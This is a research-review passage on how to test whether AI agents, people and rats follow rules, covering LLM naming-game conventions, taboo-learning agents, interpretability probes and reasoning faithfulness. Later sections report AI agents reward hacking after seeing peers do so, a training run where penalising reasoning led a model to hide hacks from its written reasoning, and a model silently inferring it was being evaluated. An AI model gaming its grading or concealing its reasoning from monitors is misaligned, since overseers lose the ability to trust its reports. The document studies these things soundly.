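In Anagnou and Salge's second language-model case, *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, the agents do respond to one another. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play the naming game. At each step, two agents chosen at random each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees its last five interactions, and its prompt describes a game with one other player without mentioning a group.

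Each group settled on a single letter, even though nothing rewarded the group as a whole for agreeing. With three of the four models, this took no more than 15 rounds. Different runs ended on different letters, but groups settled on some letters much more often than others.

Every agent in a group ran on the same model, which makes agreement easier to reach and its cause harder to identify. When agents chose from the whole alphabet, the groups always settled on A, because individual agents overwhelmingly picked A before interacting. If each copy picks A 99% of the time, 24 copies that never interact will all pick it in 79% of runs (0.99²⁴). The first control for a shared origin is therefore to give the same choice to an equal number of isolated copies and measure how often they all agree. With ten letters and no strong preference, 24 isolated copies would almost never agree, so agreement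 in that version of the game must come from interaction.

That control can miss preferences that appear only with experience. In a game with the letters Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction, 48.7% in their second and 56.3% in their third. The shift came from how they responded to failure. Agents that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 84.8% of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. All copies respond in this uneven way, so a group of them drifts towards M even though each agent looks unbiased when its memory is empty.

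Isolated copies should therefore also receive some history, such as recorded moves from other runs. Groups that mix models from several developers would be a stronger control, because their members are less likely to share quirks. Flint Ashery and colleagues left mixed groups for future work.

They tested how firmly a group held to its letter by adding agents that always played the other one. The share of these agents needed to overturn the group's choice ranged from 2% (one agent among 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with.

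### Did the models just recognise the game?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue that the models may be repeating what their training data says about such games. When they showed a model the prompt, it identified a coordination game, recommended repeating a choice that had worked, and predicted rapid agreement. They also think agreement is trivial when agents keep the last word that produced a match.

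In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that this advice applies to a pair of players, and that agreement in a pair doesn't produce agreement in a group. Each model they questioned treated the game as having a single opponent. If every pair kept using the first word that worked, different pairs would use different words.

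A simple calculation supports the reply. If each agent keeps its letter after a match and adopts its partner's letter after a mismatch, an agent using Q and one using M swap letters when they meet. The number of agents using each letter stays the same, so a group that followed this rule exactly would never reach agreement. The Llama 3.1 agents followed it almost exactly in their second interaction, keeping a successful letter 99.4% of the time and switching after a failure 97.3% of the time. The agreement must therefore depend on what agents do with longer memories.

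The reply doesn't rule out that each agent plays sensibly because of its training text. The convention passes Anagnou and Salge's three tests, but they have reservations because the researchers supplied the stake by prompting the agents to maximise their points. The experiment shows that language models can sustain a norm when someone gives them a reason to, but not which norms they would form from concerns of their own.

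The result also depends on the size of the group. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with four models and eleven pairs of words, recorded how likely each model was to pick each word after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate large groups. Interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that individual agents already had, or create one where they had none. Given "her" and "his", groups running two of the models settled on "her" and groups running the other two settled on "his", although individual agents had started with nearly identical preferences.

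Larger groups were more predictable. For one model and pair of words, agents settled on the favoured word in 63% of runs with the smallest groups shown, then in 72%, 98% and 100% as the groups grew. Beyond a certain size, every run that reached agreement ended on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

Above the threshold, the convention fails Anagnou and Salge's third test, so they no longer count it as a norm. The same game with the same model can therefore produce a norm in a small group and a predetermined outcome in a large one. Researchers who test only one group size can't tell how general their result is. Size may affect other kinds of agreement differently. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) studied opinions in groups of 20 to 500 and found that the agents' tendency to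 follow the majority held steady or grew slightly with size, while their built-in bias towards one side tended to shrink.

### A taboo on poisonous berries

Agents that start with random weights bring no habits from human text. In *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train groups of eight such agents to look for berries on a grid. The berries came in 24 colours and were worth 4 points each. The pink ones were poisonous, and a hundred steps after eating one, an agent earned only 1 point per berry.

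The delay makes the poison very hard to learn about, because an agent eats many other berries before anything goes wrong. The training method adds to the difficulty. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, reports that the agents learned from recorded stretches of 100 steps, so a pink berry and its effect never fell within the same stretch. Groups with no rules never learned to avoid pink berries.

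In other groups, pink berries were taboo. An agent that ate one immediately changed colour in the view of the others, though it couldn't see the change itself. Any agent could fire a "punishing beam" at a neighbour, with these effects on their scores:

| Target of the beam | Agent that fires | Agent it hits | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has broken a taboo | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Has not broken a taboo | −20 | −35 | −55 |

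One punishment took away as many points as a poisoned agent lost over almost twelve berries, and it could come much sooner than the poison's effect. An agent could therefore learn to avoid pink berries without connecting them to the poison.

A third set of groups had the same taboo plus a second one on a harmless berry, which Köster and colleagues call a silly rule. One would expect the second taboo to make the groups worse off, since agents lose a source of food and spend time punishing one another for eating a harmless berry.

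Early in training, agents in all the groups learned to stop firing at innocent neighbours. In groups with taboos, they also got better at hitting offenders. Agents in the groups with the extra taboo ate more forbidden berries at this stage and punished one another more often, as one would expect with twice as many taboos to break.

Later, punishments and violations fell together, and they fell faster and further in the groups with two taboos. By the middle of training, agents in those groups were eating fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with one taboo. They also spent less time poisoned, and their groups earned more points overall, even after subtracting the points lost to punishment. The researchers divided training into ten periods and corrected for the ten comparisons. The gain in total points was statistically significant in the third and fourth periods.

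The harmless-berry rule sped up learning. Late in training, the groups with two taboos still avoided the poison better, but they no longer earned more points overall.

### Why a pointless rule can help

Köster and colleagues argue that punishing is a general skill, while obeying has to be learned separately for each rule. An agent punishes an offender by noticing its changed colour, getting close, aiming and firing, and these steps are the same whichever berry the offender ate. But to obey a rule, the agent has to learn which berry to leave alone.

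An agent that picks berries at random breaks a taboo with one berry in 24 when there is one taboo, and with one in 12 when there are two. The extra rule gives the other agents about twice as many offenders to practise punishing. As they improve, punishment follows violations more quickly and reliably, so agents can more easily learn which berry caused it. This helps them learn to avoid both taboo berries, including the poisonous one.

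The timing fits this account, since effective punishment came before obedience. Among the 15 populations with one taboo, those that punished more early on also spent less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). With two taboos, the correlation was −0.50 and could have been due to chance. These correlations support the account only modestly, because a population that learned everything quickly would also punish early and avoid the poison sooner. A more direct test would start a one-taboo population with agents that already punish well. If practice at punishing is what matters, adding the harmless-berry rule should then make little difference.

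In the earlier version of the study, some populations with one taboo relapsed into firing at innocent agents but none with two taboos did, which suggests a second benefit of the extra rule. Köster and colleagues also varied the number of agents, the number of berry colours and the delay before the poison acted. The advantage of the extra rule tended to be larger with more agents and with a harder learning problem, but not consistently. It was largest with eight agents, the standard setting. However, they had chosen the period for this comparison because the standard setting showed an advantage then, which may have exaggerated the advantage in that setting.

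The researchers also put frozen copies of the agents in an empty room with a single object. Copies from the groups with taboos were slow to approach the forbidden berries, although nobody was there to punish them. This shows that individual agents had learned to avoid the berries and weren't just reacting to their neighbours. Because the copies were frozen, the test doesn't show that the avoidance would continue after punishment stopped.

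The agents learned the harmless-berry rule from one another, but someone who saw only one agent's choices would see it avoiding good food for no apparent reason and could easily mistake the rule for a self-imposed constraint. The researchers, not the groups, chose which berries were forbidden, and the environment identified offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them. Every group with the same settings received the same taboos, so the taboos would probably fail Anagnou and Salge's third test. The experiment is about how agents learn to enforce and obey a rule that the researchers chose.

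### Following a rule when nobody is watching

Other agents can also influence whether an agent obeys a rule just by setting an example. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with teams of AI agents in which 94% of agents broke an explicit rule after seeing a colleague's breach accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only work that followed the rule. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never followed the bad example.

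In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) measured how other people's example affects rule-following, separately from several other motives. In their main task, a participant moves a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then on to a finishing line. The participant starts with 20 units of money, worth a dollar in total, and loses one unit every second. The instructions state that the rule is to wait for green, which takes 12 seconds. They also make clear that anyone can go through on red and keep more money. Participants are alone and anonymous, and going through on red carries no penalty and harms nobody.

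Even so, 70% waited. The share was 58% among people who first had to answer questions about how much each choice would earn them. Rule-followers gave up about half of their possible earnings. The traffic light wasn't essential, since 60% waited in an abstract version with a grey area and a cross. A fear of losing the online payment doesn't seem to explain the result either, because 60% of students waited in a university laboratory.

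Gächter and colleagues consider four possible reasons for obeying: respect for the rule itself, expectations about what other people do or approve of, concern for others, and material incentives. The basic task removes concern for others and makes obedience costly. The researchers then added motives one at a time, with different people in each version:

| Version of the task | Share who waited |
|---|---|
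| Basic task | 55% |
| Going through on red also cancels a $1 donation to charity | 61% |
| As above, with a 10% chance of losing all earnings for going through on red | 62% |
| As above, with a 90% chance of losing them | 78% |

Most of the obedience occurred before any of these motives was introduced. To find out how much of it depended on expectations, Gächter and colleagues had other participants choose what to do in five scenarios, from one where almost nobody else obeyed to one where almost everyone did. The share who waited rose from 36% in the first to 60% in the last. About 23% waited in all five, and a similar share did so when the scenarios instead varied how many people disapproved of breaking the rule. The researchers take this share as a lower bound on how many people obey out of respect for the rule itself.

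People also responded to real examples. On a second attempt at the task, 77% of participants waited if they saw nobody else. In groups of two or more peers, a single peer who broke the rule lowered that share by about 8 percentage points, while peers who all obeyed made little difference. When all six peers went through on red, 55% of participants still waited. People who had seen more violations were also slightly more likely to break the rule later, when they were alone again.

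The experimenter stated the rule, so these people weren't following one of their own making. Some may have waited simply because the experimenter wanted them to. Gächter and colleagues accept this, since a rule is a demand for a certain behaviour. But the obedience persisted where nobody could reward or punish it, as one would expect of an internalised norm. The participants had spent their lives among people who enforce rules, so the experiment can't show how much of their respect for rules came from that enforcement.

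The same task would be harder to interpret with a language model, because training usually rewards models for following instructions, and a model that waited for green might only be following its prompt. The maze allows a better test because the rule can be left out of the prompt. A newcomer could watch the other agents pass the blue corridor without entering it, then continue alone in a maze where the corridor is a shortcut to the exit. If it knew about the shortcut and still took the longer route, while newcomers that hadn't watched any agents took the shortcut, the other agents' example would be the likely cause.

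## Evidence from inside the network and from what agents say

Two agents can pass every available test of a rule but apply it in different ways. For example, two maze agents might have practised with doors and corridors in fifty colours, and both now avoid any corridor whose floor matches the entrance door. One compares the two colours, while the other has learned fifty separate prohibitions, such as "red door, keep out of red". They will behave identically in any new maze that uses those fifty colours, but only the first shows symbolic abstraction, meaning that it represents the relation "same colour" separately from the particular colours.

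A fifty-first colour would separate them, but a researcher can't always supply one. A language model, for instance, has a fixed vocabulary and has usually encountered all of it. If the agent is a neural network, the researcher can look inside it instead.

### Reading information out and showing that the network uses it

While a network runs, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A researcher can train a small classifier, known as a probe, to predict something from these numbers, such as the colour of the floor ahead. If the probe works on new cases, the activations contain information about the colour, but the network may not use it. For example, an agent that can see the floor will probably encode the floor's colour in its activations even if it picks its route by the width of the corridors.

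*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes that detect reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task as intended. The probes pick up a signal that accompanies the hacking. That is enough to raise an alarm, but not to show that an agent has a rule, because a rule has to guide the behaviour.

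Researchers can test whether a network's internal activity causes an agent to follow a rule by changing the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes as the rule predicts. For example, if the activity for a blue floor keeps the agent out of an area, replacing it with the activity for a grey floor should let the agent walk in. The prediction has to be specific, because almost any large change to a network's activations will disrupt its behaviour somehow.

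### Patterns made of arbitrary words

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for symbolic abstraction in Llama 3 70B, an open language model. Each prompt contained two complete examples of a pattern and an incomplete third. In the ABA pattern, the third word repeats the first, so after "lamp river lamp" and "stone cup stone", the correct next word after "glove train" is "glove". In the ABB pattern, the third word repeats the second, so the answer is "train". The researchers drew the words at random, so associations between particular words couldn't help. The model completed 95% of the patterns correctly.

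The proposed explanation involves attention heads. An attention head is a component that selects earlier positions in the text and copies information from them to the current one. According to Yang and colleagues, three kinds work in sequence:

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in the early layers, work on the third word of each complete example. They find the earlier word that matches it and copy that word's position, not the word. The second "lamp" in "lamp river lamp" gets a label that amounts to "same as the first", which serves as the variable A.
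2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in the middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They collect the labels from the complete examples and predict the label of the missing word.
3. **Retrieval heads**, in the late layers, find the word in the incomplete example that fits the predicted label and copy the word itself.

To test the first stage, the researchers copied activations from one prompt into another. Here is the design with invented words and only one of the two complete examples:

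| Prompt | Complete example | Incomplete example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | lamp river lamp | glove train | glove |
| Donor | river lamp lamp | train glove | glove |
| Original, with the donor's activity at the third word | lamp river lamp | glove train | train, if the activity carries the pattern |

In both prompts, the third word is "lamp" and the correct answer is "glove". If the copied activity contained only the word "lamp", or only the donor's answer, the model should still answer "glove". "Train" is wrong for both prompts, and the model should favour it only if it applies the donor's pattern to the original's words.

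The researchers scored each attention head by how far copying its output moved the model towards the predicted answer:

s = (L₁ − L₂) after copying − (L₁ − L₂) before copying

L₁ is the model's raw score for the predicted answer ("train") and L₂ is its raw score for the original answer ("glove"). If "glove" scores 5 points higher than "train" before the copying and 2 points lower afterwards, s is 2 − (−5) = 7.

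The effects appeared where the account predicts. Copying had an effect in the early layers at the third word of each example and in the middle layers at the end of the prompt. To find the retrieval heads, the researchers used a donor with the same pattern and swapped only the two words of the incomplete example, which had an effect in later layers.

Switching heads off, starting with the highest-scoring ones, made the probability of the correct answer fall rapidly to zero. Starting with the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers gave the same result only after almost all the heads were off. So the model needs the high-scoring heads for this task, and general damage doesn't explain the failure.

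This is strong evidence that the model uses a relation between words, at least in this task. Calling the mechanism "symbolic" may overstate what the tests support. The variables A and B amount to "same as the first word" and "same as the second word", so the mechanism could be specific to matching and position. The outputs of the first two kinds of head also retained some information about the particular words, and Yang and colleagues accept that the model only approximates their three-stage scheme. The copying tests used 20 prompts that the model had already answered correctly.

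The symbolic induction heads were largely the same heads that produce "function vectors", which are compact representations of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. The heads' scores for these two roles had a correlation of 0.82. These heads may therefore do a more general job than handling symbols.

### Equal accuracy, different mechanisms

The experiment used a Llama model that was already trained, so it can't show how the mechanism arose. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained much smaller networks from scratch on a similar task. The input was one complete example and the first two words of another.

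For the intervention, the researchers recorded the activations at the third word in 1,000 ABA prompts and 1,000 ABB prompts and took the difference between the two averages. They then added this difference to the activations for a new ABA prompt and checked whether the network gave the ABB answer, and did the reverse for ABB prompts. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network gave the other pattern's answer.

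Networks with the same accuracy had very different flip rates. When they first reached 95% accuracy on new prompts, networks trained with a vocabulary of 50 words had a flip rate of 0%. With 100 words it was 5%, and with 500 or more it was close to 100%. Replacing the original two patterns with ten longer ones raised the 100-word rate to 95%. Varied training seems to push a network towards learning a general relation.

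Li and Webb think the small-vocabulary networks first relied on simple statistics about individual words. But in this version of the task, every word was equally likely to appear in either pattern, so no single word could indicate the answer. A network with 50 words might instead learn a separate matching check for each word, like the agent with fifty colour prohibitions. With 10,000 words, it would need 10,000 checks. Nobody has shown that the networks did this, and a low flip rate isn't enough to establish it, because the intervention may have missed the form in which the network stored the pattern.

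In another experiment, Li and Webb tied words to roles, so that some words only ever appeared as A and others only as B. The flip rate was 98% when no words were tied and near 0% when all were, although both kinds of network were almost perfect on ordinary new prompts. However, Li and Webb measured the flip rate on prompts that reversed the words' roles. With a vocabulary of 100, networks trained with all words tied also gave wrong answers on such prompts, so a held-out test that included them would have identified these networks without examining their internals.

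Li and Webb's use of probes shows how to make a readout more informative. In ABA prompts, the word that plays role A is always the right answer, so a probe trained on those prompts could be detecting either property. They tested the probe on ABB prompts, where the word that plays role A is not the right answer. The probe's output matched the role 100% of the time in the first five layers and the answer 100% of the time from the eighth layer on.

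The networks developed only one of the three kinds of head in Yang and colleagues' scheme, the symbol abstraction heads. They seem to have applied the pattern by gradually rotating the representations of the two query words until the right one was in position for output. A plain network without attention heads also reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, so a researcher who looked only for the three kinds of head would have missed that it uses the pattern too.

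### When the mechanism forms

If researchers have saved checkpoints, they can repeat these tests on each one and compare when the mechanism appears with when the behaviour changes. The classic case is grokking, in which a network gets its training examples right early on, fails on new ones for a long time, and then improves on them sharply.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied it in small networks that learned modular addition. This is addition that wraps round, as on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. They worked out the method the trained networks used, which was to turn addition into rotation. On a clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, the same direction as 60°, which is 2 o'clock. A network can do this with identities such as

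cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

because the right-hand side needs only the sine and cosine of each number separately.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the network's method, they could define progress measures, which track how much of the method is present at each checkpoint. For example, one could remove everything except the rotation mechanism from a checkpoint and test how well that part does sums by itself. They found three phases. The network first memorised the training sums. Then the rotation mechanism grew gradually, mostly while accuracy on new sums stayed flat. Finally, training removed the memorised answers. The small networks in the dot task also changed internally before their accuracy changed.

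*Understanding AI from the Inside* summarises a later account that treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a general one. Weight decay, which pushes a network towards smaller weights during training, favours the circuit that can produce the same answers with smaller weights. This account led to the correct prediction of "ungrokking", in which a network returns to memorised answers after further training on too few examples. An agent can therefore lose a general rule while still handling its practice cases perfectly.

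Researchers usually derive progress measures from the mechanism they find in the fully trained network, then apply them to earlier checkpoints, so these measures can't track a mechanism that nobody has identified. A checkpoint that solves the task some other way will appear to have made no progress.

Li and Webb's checkpoints show the opposite order to grokking. With vocabularies of 50 and 100 words, the networks became accurate on new prompts first, and the flip rate rose much later. With 50 words, the standard 12-layer network needed about 6.5 times as many training steps to develop the mechanism as to become accurate. A 2-layer network took longer to become accurate, but by then its flip rate was already 96%. With 500 words or more, accuracy and flip rate rose together.

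So a general rule can form before or after the agent's behaviour changes. For the maze agent, this means testing several checkpoints before and after episode 300. These results come from small networks on artificial tasks, and it is unclear whether large models go through similar phases.

### Neural patterns that shift before a rat's choices do

Researchers have also seen internal changes come before changes in behaviour in animals. Powell and Redish (2016), in *Representational changes of latent strategies in rat medial prefrontal cortex*, recorded groups of neurons in that region while rats ran laps of a maze. Damage to the region tends to leave rats able to do a task but worse at switching strategy. The researchers summarised each lap as a list of firing rates, then looked for points where the laps on each side resembled one another but differed from those on the other side.

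In one task, three rats got food for following a rule (go left, go right or alternate), and the rule changed halfway through the session. The neural pattern tended to shift after the rule changed but before the rats' choices did. But the rats typically changed their choices within two laps, so it is hard to tell which shifted first.

The other task gives better evidence, because the rats had no cue to switch. One side of the maze gave a single pellet after a second, and the other gave three pellets after a longer delay, which depended on the rat's own choices and stayed constant if the rat alternated between sides. The three rats usually favoured one side until the delay had settled, then began to alternate, typically around lap 42. The neural pattern tended to shift several laps before the behaviour did. In one session, it shifted around lap 26 and the rat's choices changed around lap 31.

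Neurons in this area also respond to movement, so a new route could look like a new strategy. Powell and Redish therefore compared only laps on which the rat had taken the same path. For instance, they could compare a left-to-right lap from the early phase with one from the later phase.

The study only recorded the neurons and didn't alter them to see whether the switch would come sooner or fail to come. Recordings from the first task also often showed a shift before lap 15, when neither the rats' choices nor the reward rule had changed, so a researcher who sees such a shift can't assume that a new strategy will follow. The study dated the change in behaviour to the lap where behaviour changed most, so smaller signs may have come earlier. In the second task, the rats paused and looked back and forth at the junction more often just before their choices changed.

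### The silent dog method

An easier way to find out what rule a person or language model is following is to ask. But the answer may describe a rule that fits the behaviour without having guided it. Behaviour analysts, psychologists who explain actions by the conditions that control them, have a procedure for testing whether the stated rule guided the behaviour.

Hayes, White and Bissett (1998), in *Protocol analysis and the "silent dog" method*, start from recordings of people thinking aloud. The name refers to the Sherlock Holmes story in which the clue is that a dog did not bark, because the first control also depends on something that doesn't happen. There are three controls:

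1. People who think aloud should perform just as well as people who do the task silently. If talking changes nothing, it probably hasn't added a process that wasn't already there.
2. Disrupting the self-talk should change performance. Otherwise the talk may be idle commentary.
3. Giving the transcript to other people should change their performance in a consistent way. This shows that the words contain enough to guide the behaviour.

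If all three hold, the researcher can conclude that the spoken rule matters for the task and that people who work silently probably use it too.

*Human schedule performance, protocol analysis, and the "silent dog" methodology* (2004) applied the method to twelve adults, six of whom reported their thoughts as they went. One schedule rewarded every eighth response, and the other rewarded a response only if at least three seconds had passed since the previous one. Certain kinds of stated rules, particularly rules about counting, were related to how people performed, which makes sense because counting helps on both schedules. But the first control requires evidence of no difference between the six who reported their thoughts and the six who did not, and a comparison of such small groups can miss even a large difference.

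### The same controls for a language-model agent

Suppose the maze agent is a language model that writes out its reasoning before each move. At the mouth of the corridor it writes, "I never enter blue corridors." The controls would look like this:

| Control | Test | Result if the written rule guides the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | Ask some copies to state the rule they are following and leave others to reason as usual | Both groups enter equally often |
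| Disruption | Change "blue" to "grey" in the reasoning before the agent moves | It enters blue corridors and avoids grey ones |
| Transcript | Give the reasoning to agents that have never seen the maze | They keep out of blue corridors too |

If the first control switches off a model's written reasoning altogether, the model's behaviour may change simply because it has fewer steps in which to work out an answer. Each word the model writes becomes input for the next, so the written reasoning is part of how it reaches that answer.

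For the second control, changing one word is better than deleting everything, for the same reason as with written memory.

The third control needs recipients that would otherwise go in. Copies of the same model may share the original agent's habits, so some copies should get a transcript with a different rule, and some recipients should run on another model. The researcher should also remove any record of the agent's moves and use a new maze, or the recipients could copy the route without using the rule.

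If the transcript changes other agents' behaviour but editing it has no effect on the original agent, the written rule is a good description of a mechanism located elsewhere, perhaps in the weights. In Quine's terms, the rule fits the behaviour but doesn't guide it. If editing the transcript also changes the original agent's behaviour, that is good evidence that the text guides the agent. None of the controls can detect a rule that the agent follows but never writes down.

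### When training changes what a model writes

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains a striking example of such a gap, which Cheng quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). In a small training run that wasn't part of any production model, a penalty for reward hacking had also covered the model's written reasoning. Over the course of training, three things changed:

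| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that go with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts, when it was probably taking more. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the fall in the original run. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

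At the end, the agent still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks in its reasoning, so the reasoning was still of some use. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the telltale features, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. The number mentioned would fall only from 89 to 80. This is a rough calculation from one small run, and it leaves out any hacks that Google failed to detect in the solutions.

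People's reports also have gaps, as the questionnaire in the dot task showed, but nobody had penalised those people for mentioning the colour. A researcher studying a language model has to find out how training affected the model's reasoning as well as its behaviour. If training rewarded or penalised statements about a rule, a change in those statements can't show when the rule changed.

Written reasoning may also become less complete even without any penalty. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Cheng adds that Gemini models are unusually good at controlling what they write in their reasoning. A model with that ability might leave a rule out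 if its prompt or training favoured doing so.

### Turning internal activity into text

Researchers have recently tried to avoid this problem by building tools that translate activations into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the language model under study. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is accurate.

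The training doesn't reward descriptions for being true or readable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code in which an unrelated word stands for "blue", as long as the second copy could decode it. Both copies start as ordinary language models, which helps keep the descriptions readable, but a plausible description can still be wrong. In the researchers' tests, the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

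During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions sometimes indicated that the model was treating its situation as an evaluation, although it had not written this anywhere. The team checked these findings with other methods. This kind of readout would be useful for studying the maze agent, which may avoid the corridor only when it infers that someone is scoring the episode.

Another tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how small changes in a layer's activations would affect the output and uses this to turn the activations into a list of words. The original version averaged over many positions in a text, some of which added a lot of noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that gives these positions less weight and then filters out spurious words. It identified the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present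 the work as preliminary. Anyone using such a filter to look for a rule should fix its settings before seeing the agent's readouts, for the same reason that they should name the rule in advance.

In December 2026, Anthropic considered these tools useful but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its activity into text is going well enough that Anthropic bases some of its working monitors on it. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is similarly cautious about monitoring in general, and describes many of the techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

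For research on rules too, a text readout seems to be a good source of hypotheses, including rules that nobody thought to list. Because it is only a readout, the researcher has to test those hypotheses with an intervention. One way is to use the second copy in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method, which turns a description back into an activation. Suppose the description at the mouth of the corridor includes "blue corridors are off limits". The researcher could change "blue" to "grey" and put the activation reconstructed from the edited description into the agent. The researcher would also do this with the unedited description as a control, because the reconstruction is imperfect and could disrupt the agent by itself. If only the edited version sends the agent into blue corridors and keeps it out of grey ones, the description has identified something that guides the agent's behaviour.
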